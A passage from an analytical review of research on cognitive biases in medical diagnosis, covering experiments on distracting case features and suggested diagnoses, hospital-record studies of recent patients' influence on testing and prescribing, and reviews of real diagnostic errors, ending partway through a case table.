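Errors linked to a distracting feature made up 21 percent of the residents' quick diagnoses and 12 percent of their reflective ones. Reflection produced 13 more correct diagnoses and 13 fewer of these errors. This is consistent with reflection helping doctors overcome distraction, but the totals don't show whether the extra correct diagnoses came from the same cases as the avoided errors. The students, who had not started their clinical training, did not benefit from reflection. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the students didn't know enough to recognise the less striking findings that mattered.

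This analysis could not show that the distracting features caused the errors, because the internists looked for those features only after the participants had answered. In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2014) therefore wrote three versions of each case, one with a distracting feature near the beginning, one with it near the end and one without it. In one case, the patient had stomach cancer, but smoking, long-term use of anti-inflammatory painkillers and a father with a stomach ulcer suggested an ulcer instead.

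The 72 residents diagnosed six simple and six complex cases. They diagnosed the complex cases correctly 43 percent of the time when there was no distracting feature, 36 percent when one appeared late in the case and 18 percent when one appeared early.

The comparison between early and late features is the most informative. Smoking, painkillers and a family history make an ulcer more likely, so mentioning them could reasonably lower the accuracy of even a doctor who weighed all the evidence perfectly. But the early and late versions contained the same findings, and their order should not affect how likely the patient is to have cancer. Moving the distracting feature from the end to the beginning still halved the residents' accuracy. This fits the idea that an active script influences how a doctor interprets later findings. The exemplar formula doesn't predict this effect unless the early feature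 also changes the attention weights, because the similarity between two complete cases doesn't depend on the order of their findings.

Late distracting features may still reduce accuracy, although the 2014 experiment found no significant harm from them. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) reports that accuracy across simple and complex cases was 54 percent without a distracting feature, 44 percent with a late one and 39 percent with an early one. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) used similar cases with 58 students in the United Arab Emirates. Their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.27 without a distracting feature, 0.17 with a late one and 0.11 with an early one. Late features led to nearly as many errors that matched the feature as early ones did.

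It is less clear whether anchoring is the right name for these errors. Martínez and Martínez point out that an anchor, as psychologists first described it, can be a meaningless number. A father's ulcer suggests a specific disease, and a doctor may then look for evidence to support that diagnosis, which would be confirmation bias. To isolate anchoring, they propose telling doctors something with no medical meaning, such as that this is their 47th patient today. If that had no effect but a father's ulcer did, "anchoring" would be a poor name for these errors.

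A detail can even mislead doctors without suggesting a particular disease. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede describe two experiments in which residents read either a neutral version of a case or one in which the patient was aggressive, distrustful or otherwise difficult. The difficult behaviour lowered diagnostic accuracy from 64 to 54 percent among 63 family medicine residents, and from 51 to 41 percent among 74 internal medicine residents. It may have drawn their attention away from the medical findings.

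Schmidt and colleagues collected these results to compare 265 residents from five experiments with two early versions of ChatGPT. Misleading material inside a case lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points for the residents, 21 for ChatGPT 4.0 and 9 for ChatGPT 3.5. An earlier look-alike case or Wikipedia entry lowered the residents' accuracy by 15 points but had no effect on ChatGPT. The 15-point figure excludes the 18 first-year residents from 2010, who had done better on look-alike cases. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2025 on real emergency cases, including 24 with misleading initial findings. Failure rates on those 24 cases ranged from 6.9 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 26.4 percent for GPT-5.1. No doctors took the same test. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported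 Health Consultations*, the accuracy of six models fell markedly when simulated patients gave biased accounts of their illness.

### Diagnoses suggested by a colleague

Family doctors, nurses and ambulance crews often suggest a diagnosis before a patient reaches hospital. Most of these suggestions are right, so hospital doctors might learn to trust them and then accept a wrong one. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 38 residents. Half judged four cases with correct suggestions, then four with incorrect ones. The others saw the incorrect suggestions first. All the residents had 75 seconds to read each case and agree or disagree with the suggestion.

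Seeing correct suggestions first did not make the residents more likely to accept incorrect ones. Residents who started with the correct suggestions rejected an average of 2.53 of the four incorrect ones, compared with 2.16 for those who started with the incorrect ones. The difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to the prediction. Four cases may be too few to build trust in a source, especially since the residents agreed with only 80 percent of the correct suggestions.

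The residents also accepted many of the incorrect suggestions. The paper reports that they accepted 52 percent, but the share calculated from the residents' scores is about 41 percent. Even the lower figure is high. In a pilot study, 15 similar residents who received no suggestions correctly diagnosed 82 percent of the cases that later came with an incorrect one. A resident who recognises a bacterial infection of the bowel should reject the suggestion that it is a flare-up of ulcerative colitis, so we would expect residents to reject at least 82 percent of the incorrect suggestions. They rejected only about 59 percent. The suggestions probably kept some residents from reaching a diagnosis they could have made on their own, although the pilot study was small.

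A later experiment, reported in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022), did not find this effect. The researchers wrote six cases as letters from a family doctor to an emergency department. Each letter gave the main complaint either alone or with a correct or incorrect diagnosis. The participants were medical interns, who are senior students training in hospitals.

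| Average per intern | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Number of diagnoses considered | 1.85 | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| Time per case | 120 seconds | 134 seconds | 140 seconds |

The suggestions had no significant effect on accuracy or time, but the interns considered fewer diagnoses when the letter contained a suggestion. A shorter list is a disadvantage if the first diagnosis is wrong. The main analysis included only 39 interns, so the experiment could have missed a drop in accuracy of up to about ten percentage points from incorrect suggestions.

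One of the six patients was breathless because of heart failure. All 12 interns who received no suggestion diagnosed it correctly, and so did 10 of the 11 whose letter suggested pneumonia. A wrong suggestion may do little harm when the correct diagnosis comes to mind so easily, but in the case of the man with a clot, the disease that comes to mind easily is the wrong one.

The two experiments also used different tasks. Van den Berge's residents only had to agree or disagree, under time pressure, whereas the interns wrote their own diagnosis with no time limit. Staal and colleagues suggest that the interns, being inexperienced, analysed each case rather than relying on recognition. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, an experiment with 39 participants, framing a case affected whether people named the intended diagnosis and how early. Evidently framing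 can influence a diagnosis, but how much depends on the case, the task and probably the doctor.

### Who resists

Comparing doctors who give in to a bias with those who resist it may show what protects the second group. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* that doctors resist if they know the features that distinguish look-alike diseases. For example, a doctor who strongly associates a single swollen calf with a clot should be harder to mislead with the words "heart failure".

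The experiment repeated the look-alike design with 62 residents. After diagnosing the cases, the residents took a rapid test of their knowledge of each disease. A screen showed the disease's name, then 24 findings, one at a time. The residents had at most two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to the disease. The researchers scored only the discriminating findings and divided the residents into higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves.

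| Planted diagnoses per resident, out of 4 cases | After a look-alike case | Without a look-alike case |
|---|---|---|
| Lower knowledge | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Higher knowledge | 0.35 | 0.52 |

After a look-alike case, residents with less knowledge gave 0.97 planted diagnoses on average, compared with 0.35 for those with more. Some residents would have given these diagnoses anyway (last column), so a better measure of the bias is how much the earlier case changed each group's errors. Errors rose by about 0.35 in the lower-knowledge group and fell by about 0.16 in the higher-knowledge group. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was (p = 0.03). Across all residents, the bias was again too small to distinguish from chance.

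Residents with more knowledge and those with less both spent about 79 seconds on a case that followed a look-alike, slightly longer than the 76 seconds they averaged on other cases. Mamede and colleagues take this as a sign that both groups noticed something was wrong, but only those with enough knowledge could work out what it was.

Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, found a similar pattern for anchoring. They tested 68 residents' knowledge of discriminating features for six diseases. A week later, the residents diagnosed six cases of those diseases, and three of the cases contained an early distracting feature. The higher- and lower-knowledge groups did about equally well on the cases without a distracting feature, but when there was one, the higher-knowledge group gave the diagnosis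 it suggested less often (p = 0.02).

Distracting features made the residents slower and less confident, but the two groups did not differ in time or confidence on those cases. Knowledge, unlike time or confidence, therefore predicted who would resist the distraction. Testing knowledge a week earlier also removed a weakness of the 2020 experiment, in which the residents had diagnosed the cases just before the knowledge test, so their diagnoses might have affected their answers.

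Al Essa's students read cases faster when a distracting feature appeared early, spending 0.44 seconds per word compared with 0.49 on cases without a distracting feature. They also read the physical examination faster, at 0.41 seconds per word rather than 0.49. Al Essa and colleagues interpret this as premature closure, but acknowledge that students looking only for confirmation might also read faster.

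The residents may have slowed down because they knew enough to notice that some findings didn't fit. But the instructions could also explain the difference. Al Essa and colleagues told the students to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible and remember that first impressions are often correct, which is close to telling them to settle on a diagnosis prematurely. Testing students and residents with the same instructions could separate the two explanations.

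### Does the knowledge cause the resistance?

Residents who know more discriminating features may also be more able, more careful or better read. In the 2020 experiment, the two knowledge groups reported similar experience with the diseases, and in the 2024 experiment, the two groups did equally well on cases without a distracting feature. These results make a general difference in ability less likely but don't rule it out. For example, the residents who know more might also tend to check their first impressions, which would help only when the first impression is wrong.

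A stronger test is to give some doctors the knowledge and see whether they become harder to mislead. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, did this with 91 second-year residents in Brazil. They randomly assigned each resident to practise on diseases that cause either long-lasting diarrhoea or jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes. In a session of about two hours, the residents compared possible diagnoses for each case, listed the findings that would separate them and checked their lists against those of experts.

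A week later, each resident read a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, and then diagnosed three new cases of diarrhoea and three of jaundice. None of the six new patients had the disease described in the earlier case. Each resident had therefore received training relevant to half of the test cases, and had read a case that resembled half of them.

| Type of test case | Accuracy, from 0 to 1 | Planted diagnoses, out of 3 cases |
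|---|---|---|
| Trained, after a look-alike | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Trained, no look-alike | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Untrained, after a look-alike | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Untrained, no look-alike | 0.36 | 0.36 |

After a look-alike case, training raised residents' accuracy from 0.24 to 0.40 (p = 0.004) and halved the number of times they gave the planted diagnosis. The researchers assigned the training at random, so differences in ability or carefulness probably don't explain these results. This is good evidence that training residents on a group of diseases helps them diagnose those diseases when a recent case might mislead them.

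It is less certain that the training protects against bias in particular. The paper reports that bias lowered the scores of "non-immunised" residents by 0.17 points, from 0.41 to 0.24. But these residents had trained on the other group of diseases, and the 0.41 comes from cases they had trained for, while the 0.24 comes from cases they had not. On untrained cases alone, the drop is smaller, at 0.12 points (from 0.36 to 0.24).

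If training protects specifically against bias, it should help more after a look-alike case than without one. Training raised accuracy by 0.16 after a look-alike and by 0.05 without one, a difference of 0.11. This comparison is mathematically equivalent to the paper's overall comparison between "immunised" and "non-immunised" residents, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The paper's significant interaction (p = 0.02) is equivalent to the improvement in average accuracy across both kinds of case, from 0.30 to about 0.41 with training. The data suggest specific protection against bias, but they also fit a general improvement in diagnosis.

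The trial also cannot show that teaching discriminating features produced the benefit. The residents also practised on whole cases, received feedback and spent two hours thinking about the diseases they would meet again. They might have remembered a practice patient who resembled a test patient, as exemplar theory would predict. Mamede and colleagues acknowledge in the other 2020 paper that the training probably improved the residents' understanding of the diseases in general. A second group that studied the same cases without comparing diagnoses would help isolate the effect of discriminating features.

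The evidence on time needs similar caution. The 2024 experiment did not control how long residents thought, and people spend more time on cases they find difficult, which could hide any benefit from the extra thought. Two groups can also spend the same amount of time differently, for instance if one rereads the distracting feature while the other looks for findings that don't fit it.

The reflection experiments did vary how people thought. Residents improved within minutes, too quickly to have learned much medicine, so they must have failed to use some of what they already knew when they answered quickly. Lack of knowledge therefore can't explain all of their errors, although in the 2012 analysis reflection didn't help students who had little knowledge to draw on. Neither the training trial nor the reflection experiments randomly assigned both knowledge and reflection, so they can't show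 how much each adds to the other.

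## Hospital records and the effect of recent patients

Hospital records show what doctors did for real patients in ordinary care, often over hundreds of thousands of visits. In experiments, doctors know they are being studied and usually diagnose written cases. The records list tests, prescriptions and diagnoses but not what the doctor was thinking, so researchers must infer a bias from patterns in the decisions. Two studies of American veterans' emergency departments cover patients much like the breathless man.

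### Testing for clots after finding one

Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, examined whether doctors test patients with shortness of breath for pulmonary embolism more often after diagnosing a case. The records covered 416,720 visits for shortness of breath to 7,370 doctors at 104 hospitals between 2011 and 2018. The doctors ordered a D-dimer test, a chest CT scan or both at 9.0 percent of visits, and diagnosed an embolism during the visit at 1.2 percent.

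Ly compared how often each doctor tested for embolism before and after seeing a patient who had one, adjusting for recent surgery, cancer, a fast pulse and other signs of risk. In the ten days after that patient's diagnosis, the share of breathless patients whom doctors tested was 1.4 percentage points higher than in the ten days before (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), an increase of about 15 percent over the usual rate. The testing rate did not differ significantly from the rate before the diagnosis in any ten-day period over the following 50 days, and Ly concluded that the increase did not persist.

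Several checks suggest that seeing the embolism patient led the doctors to test more for clots. Their later patients were no older and had no higher measured risk of a clot. The doctors did not order more thyroid tests or hand x-rays, so they had not started testing more for everything. They also did not test more for clots after diagnosing a collapsed lung. Fear of lawsuits is an unlikely explanation, because patients cannot sue these doctors for malpractice.

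The fading is less certain than the conclusion suggests. The confidence interval for every later ten-day period includes an increase of 1.4 percentage points. The share of patients doctors tested was 0.87 points higher in the 60 days after the embolism than in the 60 days before. If the increase had lasted only ten days, and doctors had seen patients at a steady rate, the 60-day average would have risen by only about 0.23 points.

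The study's design could also produce an increase in testing without any change in how doctors think. By definition, the 60 days before the embolism patient contain no other embolism diagnoses, but the 60 days afterwards can. Ly notes that this rules out comparing how often tests found a clot before and after. It also affects the number of tests, because nearly everyone diagnosed with an embolism has been tested for it. Leaving out the 1.2 percent of visits that ended in this diagnosis lowers the overall testing rate from 9.0 to about 7.9 percent. This 1.1-point difference equals most of the increase in the first ten days and exceeds the average increase over 60 days.

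Ly's checks would not reveal this problem, since a doctor can diagnose a clot without a thyroid test. Counting only patients without an embolism, before and after, would largely remove the problem. Without that correction, the study is consistent with availability bias but is weaker evidence for it than its size suggests.

### When the triage note names heart failure

Ly and colleagues later studied the effect of triage notes, using the records of 108,019 visits by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. They excluded patients who had recently filled a prescription for blood thinners. A nurse recorded the reason for each visit in the note before the doctor saw the patient. In 4.1 percent of visits, the note mentioned heart failure as well as breathlessness.

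For each doctor, the researchers compared visits where heart failure appeared in the note with visits where it did not, adjusting for the patients' measured risk of a clot and the severity of their heart failure.

| Adjusted result | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested for an embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
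| Patients tested for BNP | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested about a third fewer patients for an embolism, and those they did test waited 15.5 minutes longer. Yet within 30 days, embolisms were about equally common whether or not the note mentioned heart failure. Ly and colleagues infer that the mention delayed some diagnoses.

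The difference in testing involves hundreds of patients, but the difference in diagnoses involves very few. Before adjustment, doctors diagnosed an embolism during 0.05 percent of the visits where the note mentioned heart failure, or about two patients. At the rate for the other visits, they would have diagnosed about eleven.

The note also accounts for very little of the overall delay. Even when it did not mention heart failure, emergency doctors found only about one in five of the embolisms diagnosed within 30 days. If the adjusted difference of 0.15 points is entirely due to the note, leaving heart failure out of every note would have led to about seven more diagnoses in the emergency department, compared with more than 900 embolisms that doctors diagnosed later. Ly and colleagues also think anchoring contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes.

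### Was it the note?

Nurses were more likely to mention heart failure in the notes of patients who had had the condition longer and had been admitted to hospital with it more often. They were less likely to mention it if the patient had a recent cancer, an earlier clot or a fast pulse. The results were similar when the researchers matched patients on such characteristics, but the records omit much that a doctor can see or ask about, such as coughing up blood, one swollen calf or two equally swollen legs. The nurse might also have known that a patient often came in with worsening heart failure.

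Ly and colleagues answer this objection with the 30-day figures. If the doctors had tested less because they saw that a clot was unlikely, fewer of these patients should have turned out to have one. The argument is reasonable, but the confidence interval runs from 0.23 percentage points fewer embolisms to 0.36 more, so the true risk could have been about a fifth lower.

Some clots may also have formed after the visit. Patients with more severe heart failure may have spent more time in hospital beds and developed more new clots, which would hide a lower risk on arrival. Conversely, some embolisms may never be found if nobody tests for them, so the patients whom doctors tested less may have had more clots than the records show.

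Another possibility is that doctors were responding to the patients rather than the note. A man who thinks his heart trouble is back may say so to the nurse and then to the doctor. The doctor would then hear it even without the note, so rewording the note would change little. Ly and colleagues cannot exclude this, but point out that if the note reflects the patient's own view, patients who held that view did not have fewer embolisms.

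Comparing nurses could help separate the two explanations. Some nurses probably tend to write down diagnoses, and others symptoms. If chance largely determines which nurse a patient sees, a difference in testing between the two groups of nurses' patients would show the effect of the nurse's wording.

Ly and colleagues call their result evidence of anchoring bias, but "framing effect" is a more exact term. The records don't show whether the doctors kept a diagnosis of heart failure after finding evidence against it. The doctors may never have looked for such evidence, for example by comparing the patient's calves.

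### After a treatment goes wrong

Other record studies examine treatment rather than diagnosis, and start with an adverse event that a doctor would remember. Choudhry and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, studied doctors in Ontario. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes. Warfarin prevents many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding.

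The researchers identified 530 doctors who had a patient with a major bleed on warfarin and who treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in the 90 days before and after the bleed. For each doctor, they compared the last patient before the bleed with the first one after it. The share of patients who received warfarin fell from 48.5 to 41.9 percent. The researchers repeated the comparison for later periods, and for doctors whose patient had a stroke while not taking warfarin.

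| Days after the event | Odds of prescribing warfarin after a bleed, relative to before | Odds after a stroke, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 91–180 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| 181–270 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| 271–360 | 0.72 | 1.23 |

A value of 0.60 means that a doctor who had prescribed warfarin to 48 percent of such patients would now prescribe it to about 36 percent. The reduction was larger after three months than at first, possibly because some doctors did not hear about the bleed immediately. Prescriptions for another heart drug did not change, so the doctors had not become warier of prescribing in general.

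If memorable events influence doctors only by coming to mind, a stroke in an untreated patient should make them prescribe more warfarin. None of the changes in prescribing after a stroke was statistically significant, but the study could reliably detect only increases of about 30 percent or more in the odds of prescribing warfarin. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that regret also matters, because doctors may feel worse about harm from a drug they prescribed than about harm from one they withheld. More than 90 percent of the patients were at high risk of stroke under the guidelines of the time, so the reduction in prescribing probably left some of them worse off.

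In *Heuristics in the delivery room* (2021), health economist Manasvini Singh found a much shorter-lived reaction among doctors delivering babies. According to UMass Amherst, Singh's university, the study covered 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors at two hospitals over 21 years. After a caesarean with complications, doctors were 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely, depending on the statistical model, to deliver the next baby vaginally. After a vaginal delivery with complications, they were 0.1 to 1.1 points more likely to perform a caesarean.

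*Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room* (Li and Colby, 2021), a commentary on the study, describes the pattern as "win-stay-lose-shift". Only the previous delivery mattered, and the effect disappeared if more than 72 hours had passed. Li and Colby report that switching led to slightly worse outcomes for mothers and babies. Bapu Jena, a doctor and health policy researcher writing in Tradeoffs, finds the analysis convincing but notes that the records don't contain the original plan for each birth. The records therefore can't establish that a doctor changed the plan because of the earlier complication.

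Patient Safety Solutions' *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Delivery Room* (2021) repeats an estimate of about 23 potentially inappropriate caesareans and 50 potentially inappropriate vaginal deliveries per hospital per year. These numbers are probably too high. The two hospitals each averaged about 2,060 deliveries a year, and 1.1 and 2.4 percent of 2,060 are about 23 and 49. The estimate therefore seems to apply these percentages, which are the largest effects, to every delivery, although the effects can occur only after a delivery with complications.

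### An hour of extra tests

A difficult patient can also affect how a doctor treats people with unrelated problems. Chodick, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Encounters and Within-Physician Practice Variability*, studied Israeli family doctors who had just seen a patient with newly diagnosed cancer. They matched 5,368 of these visits with visits the same doctors had on the same weekday, at a similar time of day, in other years. Patients booked their own appointments without knowing who came before them, so the next few patients should have been similar on both kinds of day.

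After doctors saw the cancer patient, the share of visits in which they ordered common tests rose by 1.2 percentage points from the usual 27.4 percent. The increase lasted for about eight patients, or roughly an hour. Cancer screening accounted for at most 15 percent of it. Later consultations were no shorter, so the doctors were not ordering tests to make up for lost time.

This effect differs from availability bias as psychologists usually describe it, because the extra tests were mostly for diseases other than the one the doctor had just encountered. The consultation may have made doctors more anxious about missing something serious. Chodick and colleagues could not separate this from other explanations, such as greater attention to rare but serious diseases. They also cite a study in which family doctors who had seen someone with colon cancer referred more patients for colonoscopy for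 months afterwards. Perhaps the memory of a particular disease lasts longer than a general worry does.

In the working paper *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* (2021, revised 2024), Carroll, Cutler and Jena found that emergency doctors in Florida reacted broadly to a malpractice allegation, treating each patient about 5 percent more expensively afterward. The effect was similar whether the claim led to a payment or the accuser dropped it. If the doctors had mainly been learning from their mistakes, we might expect a smaller effect after a dropped claim.

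Doctors can be aware that earlier cases influence them. In the interview study *Exploring GPs' prioritisation dilemmas*, one family doctor described wanting to phone any patient with chest pain because of an earlier incident, and called this a personal bias.

### Error or reasonable updating?

A doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism has learned something about how often breathless patients have one. How much this should change the doctor's expectations depends on how much they knew before. Suppose that a doctor's earlier knowledge is worth n patients, of whom 1.2 percent had an embolism. After one more patient with an embolism, the doctor's estimate of the rate should be

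(0.012n + 1) / (n + 1)

If n is 1,000, the estimate rises from 1.2 to 1.3 percent. If n is 100, it rises to 2.2 percent. A beginner who relied only on their own patients would therefore have reason to react strongly, while a doctor who also knew the published rates should hardly react at all. Testing 15 percent more patients isn't obviously too much or too little, because the right number of extra tests also depends on how many patients were already close to the doctor's threshold for testing.

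How long the reaction lasts is more informative. In the example with n = 1,000, ten more patients without an embolism would lower the estimate only from 1.30 to 1.29 percent, so a doctor who had learned from the case should still be testing slightly more weeks later. A brief rise in testing could make sense during an outbreak, but clots do not spread between patients. Singh (2019) also took rapid fading as a sign that doctors initially overreact, in the earlier conference paper *What Passed is Past?*

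By this standard, the hour of extra tests in Israel is hard to explain as learning. Chodick and colleagues add that the next few patients rarely had anything medically in common with the cancer patient, and that experienced doctors reacted as much as inexperienced ones, who had more to learn. The switching between kinds of delivery also faded too fast to be learning. The change in warfarin prescribing lasted long enough, but doctors can learn little from one bleed about a drug that researchers have tested in large trials. Ly could not establish whether the increase faded, so it remains unclear whether it reflects learning.

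Li and Colby accept that switching would be sensible if the next patient closely resembled the last, but see no reason to expect that resemblance between two women who happen to give birth one after the other. Jin, Tang and colleagues, in *Path dependency in physician decisions*, found that emergency doctors tended to make similar treatment decisions for consecutive patients, especially when the patients had similar characteristics. Exemplar theory predicts this pattern, but reasonable updating would also produce it if the shared characteristics are medically relevant. It would be a stronger sign of error if a doctor treated two patients alike because of a medically irrelevant similarity, such as both having driven a bus.

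### What would settle the question

Doctors' reaction to a recent case can improve care even if they haven't learned anything from it. If they normally test too few breathless patients, a recent embolism may push them towards the right number. Ly acknowledges that the study can't distinguish this from overtesting. Chodick and colleagues found that the extra tests went mainly to patients whom other doctors would also have been inclined to test. That makes the tests look less arbitrary, but doctors may usually test too much anyway.

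To judge whether the reaction helped, researchers would need to know what the extra tests found and what happened to untested patients. Ly's data had about 13 embolism diagnoses for every 100 patients tested. If the extra tests found clots nearly as often, and fewer patients returned later with a missed one, the reaction would have helped. If the extra tests almost never found a clot, they would mostly have cost money and exposed patients to radiation and false alarms.

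Researchers would also need a fairer comparison than the same doctor's embolism-free weeks. They could find shifts on which chance determined which doctor received the embolism patient, then compare that doctor's later patients with those of colleagues on the same shift. Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, use similar data to study how mental workload affects emergency doctors, combining nearly random pairings of patients and doctors with audit logs of how doctors use the electronic files. Such logs could help show whether a doctor who had just seen an embolism looked for different information about the next patient or only ordered more tests.

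### Do doctors improve with the cases they see?

Remembered patients should also make doctors more accurate. *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation* tested 176 students and residents in Cape Town on heart tracings of 25 conditions, and they then reported which of the conditions they had seen during their training. Without a description of the patient, the odds of a correct answer were 1.58 times as high for conditions they had seen as for those they had not. With a description, the odds were 1.46 times as high. For someone who diagnoses 65 percent of unfamiliar conditions correctly, the first figure would mean about 75 percent for familiar ones.

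The table gives the average for each group. The accuracy figures are calculated from the study's results for the individual conditions.

| Group | Conditions they had met | Tracings diagnosed correctly, without a description |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-year students | 52% | 74% |
| Sixth-year students | 63% | 64% |
| Residents | 97% | 80% |

The residents had seen the most conditions and did best, but the fourth-year students did better than the sixth-years despite having seen fewer. Experience with patients is evidently not the only influence on performance, and differences in recent teaching or motivation may have mattered more between the two student groups.

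Among the residents, the odds of a correct answer were almost six times as high for conditions they had seen as for those they had not. But the residents had seen nearly all the conditions, so this figure depends on only about 41 of their 1,350 answers in each test, the ones about conditions they had not seen. Participants reported their experience after taking the tests, so someone who recognised a tracing may have been more likely to remember having seen the condition, which would exaggerate the link. Common conditions may also be easier to diagnose.

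Hospital records could provide a better count of the patients a doctor has treated, since they don't rely on memory. Researchers could examine whether doctors who have diagnosed more embolisms miss fewer of them while ordering the same number of tests. They would have to allow for the possibility that hospitals send difficult patients to their best doctors, which would make experience look less useful than it is.

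More experienced doctors do not seem to be consistently less influenced by their last patient. Jin and colleagues found that less experienced doctors were more influenced by the previous case, as exemplar theory predicts. Chodick and colleagues found no difference by experience, and Li and Colby report that in Singh's study the more experienced doctors switched delivery method more often after a complicated birth. Such a birth may affect a doctor mainly through emotion or regret, and remembering many earlier patients might do little to weaken either.

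## Reviews of real diagnostic errors

Hospital records rarely show why a doctor missed a diagnosis. Reviewers try to find out by taking a case where the diagnosis was incorrect, reconstructing what the doctors knew and did, and looking for the point where things went wrong.

### Working back from the error

Suppose the breathless man goes home with a diagnosis of heart failure, and another hospital finds the clot four days later. A reviewer would put the notes, test results and prescriptions from his first visit in order, and perhaps interview the doctor. *A Proposed Systematic Approach to the Cognitive Autopsy for Internists*, a guide to such reconstructions, recommends starting as soon as the doctor feels ready, recording remembered thoughts and feelings as well as test results, and interviewing each person separately.

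Reviewers then classify what went wrong. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes a widely used scheme, DEER (Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research), which divides diagnosis into access to care, history, physical examination, testing, assessment, referral and follow-up. The man's doctor did not ask about operations, compare his calves or order a D-dimer test, so a reviewer could record faults in history, examination and testing. These labels show where the faults occurred but not why. The doctor may have felt sure of heart failure, may not have known how often surgery leads to clots, or may have had other patients waiting.

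Reviewers also have to decide whether a wrong diagnosis was an error, since some diseases can't be recognised at first. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two internists used a scale of 1 to 7 to rate whether the doctors had missed an opportunity to make the diagnosis. A rating of 5 or more counted as an error, and senior colleagues helped settle unclear cases. The internists read each record in chronological order, which should have helped them see the case as the treating doctors had, although they would still know how it ended once they reached the discharge letter.

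### One hundred errors in internal medicine

Both sides in the dispute over the causes of diagnostic error cite *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005). The study examined 100 errors involving internists, using records and, where possible, interviews. The errors were found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety patients were injured, and 33 of them died.

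The reviewers found cognitive factors, meaning faults in the doctors' thinking, in 74 cases, and system factors, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, in 65. Seven cases involved neither, so 46 cases had both kinds of factor, 28 had only cognitive ones and 19 had only system ones. The reviewers counted 548 separate factors in the 93 cases with any fault, about six per case, so it would be misleading to attribute a typical error to a single cause.

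The most common cause was premature closure, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon. Other common causes included misjudging the importance of a finding and failing to perceive one. The 74 percent therefore includes errors that were not caused by cognitive biases.

Premature closure is also close to a description of the error, because almost any doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis has stopped considering alternatives too soon. A doctor who stops just as early and is right seems efficient. To find out whether stopping early causes errors, reviewers would need to know how often doctors also stop early when the diagnosis is correct.

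Suppose doctors stopped early in 60 of 100 wrong diagnoses. If they also stopped early in 540 of 900 correct ones, the error rate was 10 percent whether they stopped early or not. If they stopped early in only 180 of the 900, the error rate was 25 percent when they stopped early and about 5 percent when they didn't. A review of only the 100 errors would show the same 60 early stops in both cases.

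A later review of hospital patients with suspected COVID-19, *Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients Under Investigation*, compared patients with and without diagnostic errors. Faults in history taking, examination, testing, monitoring, teamwork and clinical assessment were more common among patients with an error. When the researchers adjusted for all the faults together, only problems with clinical assessment, the stage at which doctors weigh the possible diagnoses, were still linked to errors. They estimated that eliminating these problems would prevent 79 percent of errors. This estimate is rough, with a confidence interval of 56 to 102 percent, although the true figure cannot exceed 100 percent.

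History and examination may still matter a good deal. When the researchers left assessment out of the model, they estimated that eliminating faults in any one of history, examination or testing would prevent 20 to 37 percent of errors. A doctor who never asks about surgery will probably misjudge the chance of a clot, so adjusting for the misjudgement can hide the effect of the missing question. The finding is also somewhat circular, because a reviewer who decides that the doctors missed a diagnosis has nearly decided that they assessed the patient badly. And a poor assessment could come from bias, ignorance or both.

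### A woman with "heart failure"

*An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) describes a case in which several doctors kept the same wrong diagnosis for days. The patient was obese and had diabetes, high blood pressure and rheumatoid arthritis. She spoke only Spanish, so her son gave her history without an interpreter. He wasn't sure which medicines she took, and most of her records were at another health system.

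| Time | What the doctors learned | Fit with heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Breathlessness growing over two months, crackles throughout the lungs, raised pro-BNP (a precursor of BNP), x-ray read as congestion | Good |
| Emergency department | Weight loss, slightly raised temperature, high white cell count, no leg swelling | Poor, but possible |
| Next two days | Cough and breathlessness persist despite a drug to drain fluid | Poor |
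| Day 3 | Senior radiologist agrees with the first reading but notes faint, scattered opacities | Mixed |
| Day 4 | Old medication list includes infliximab, heart scan is normal, chest CT shows innumerable tiny nodules | Very poor |

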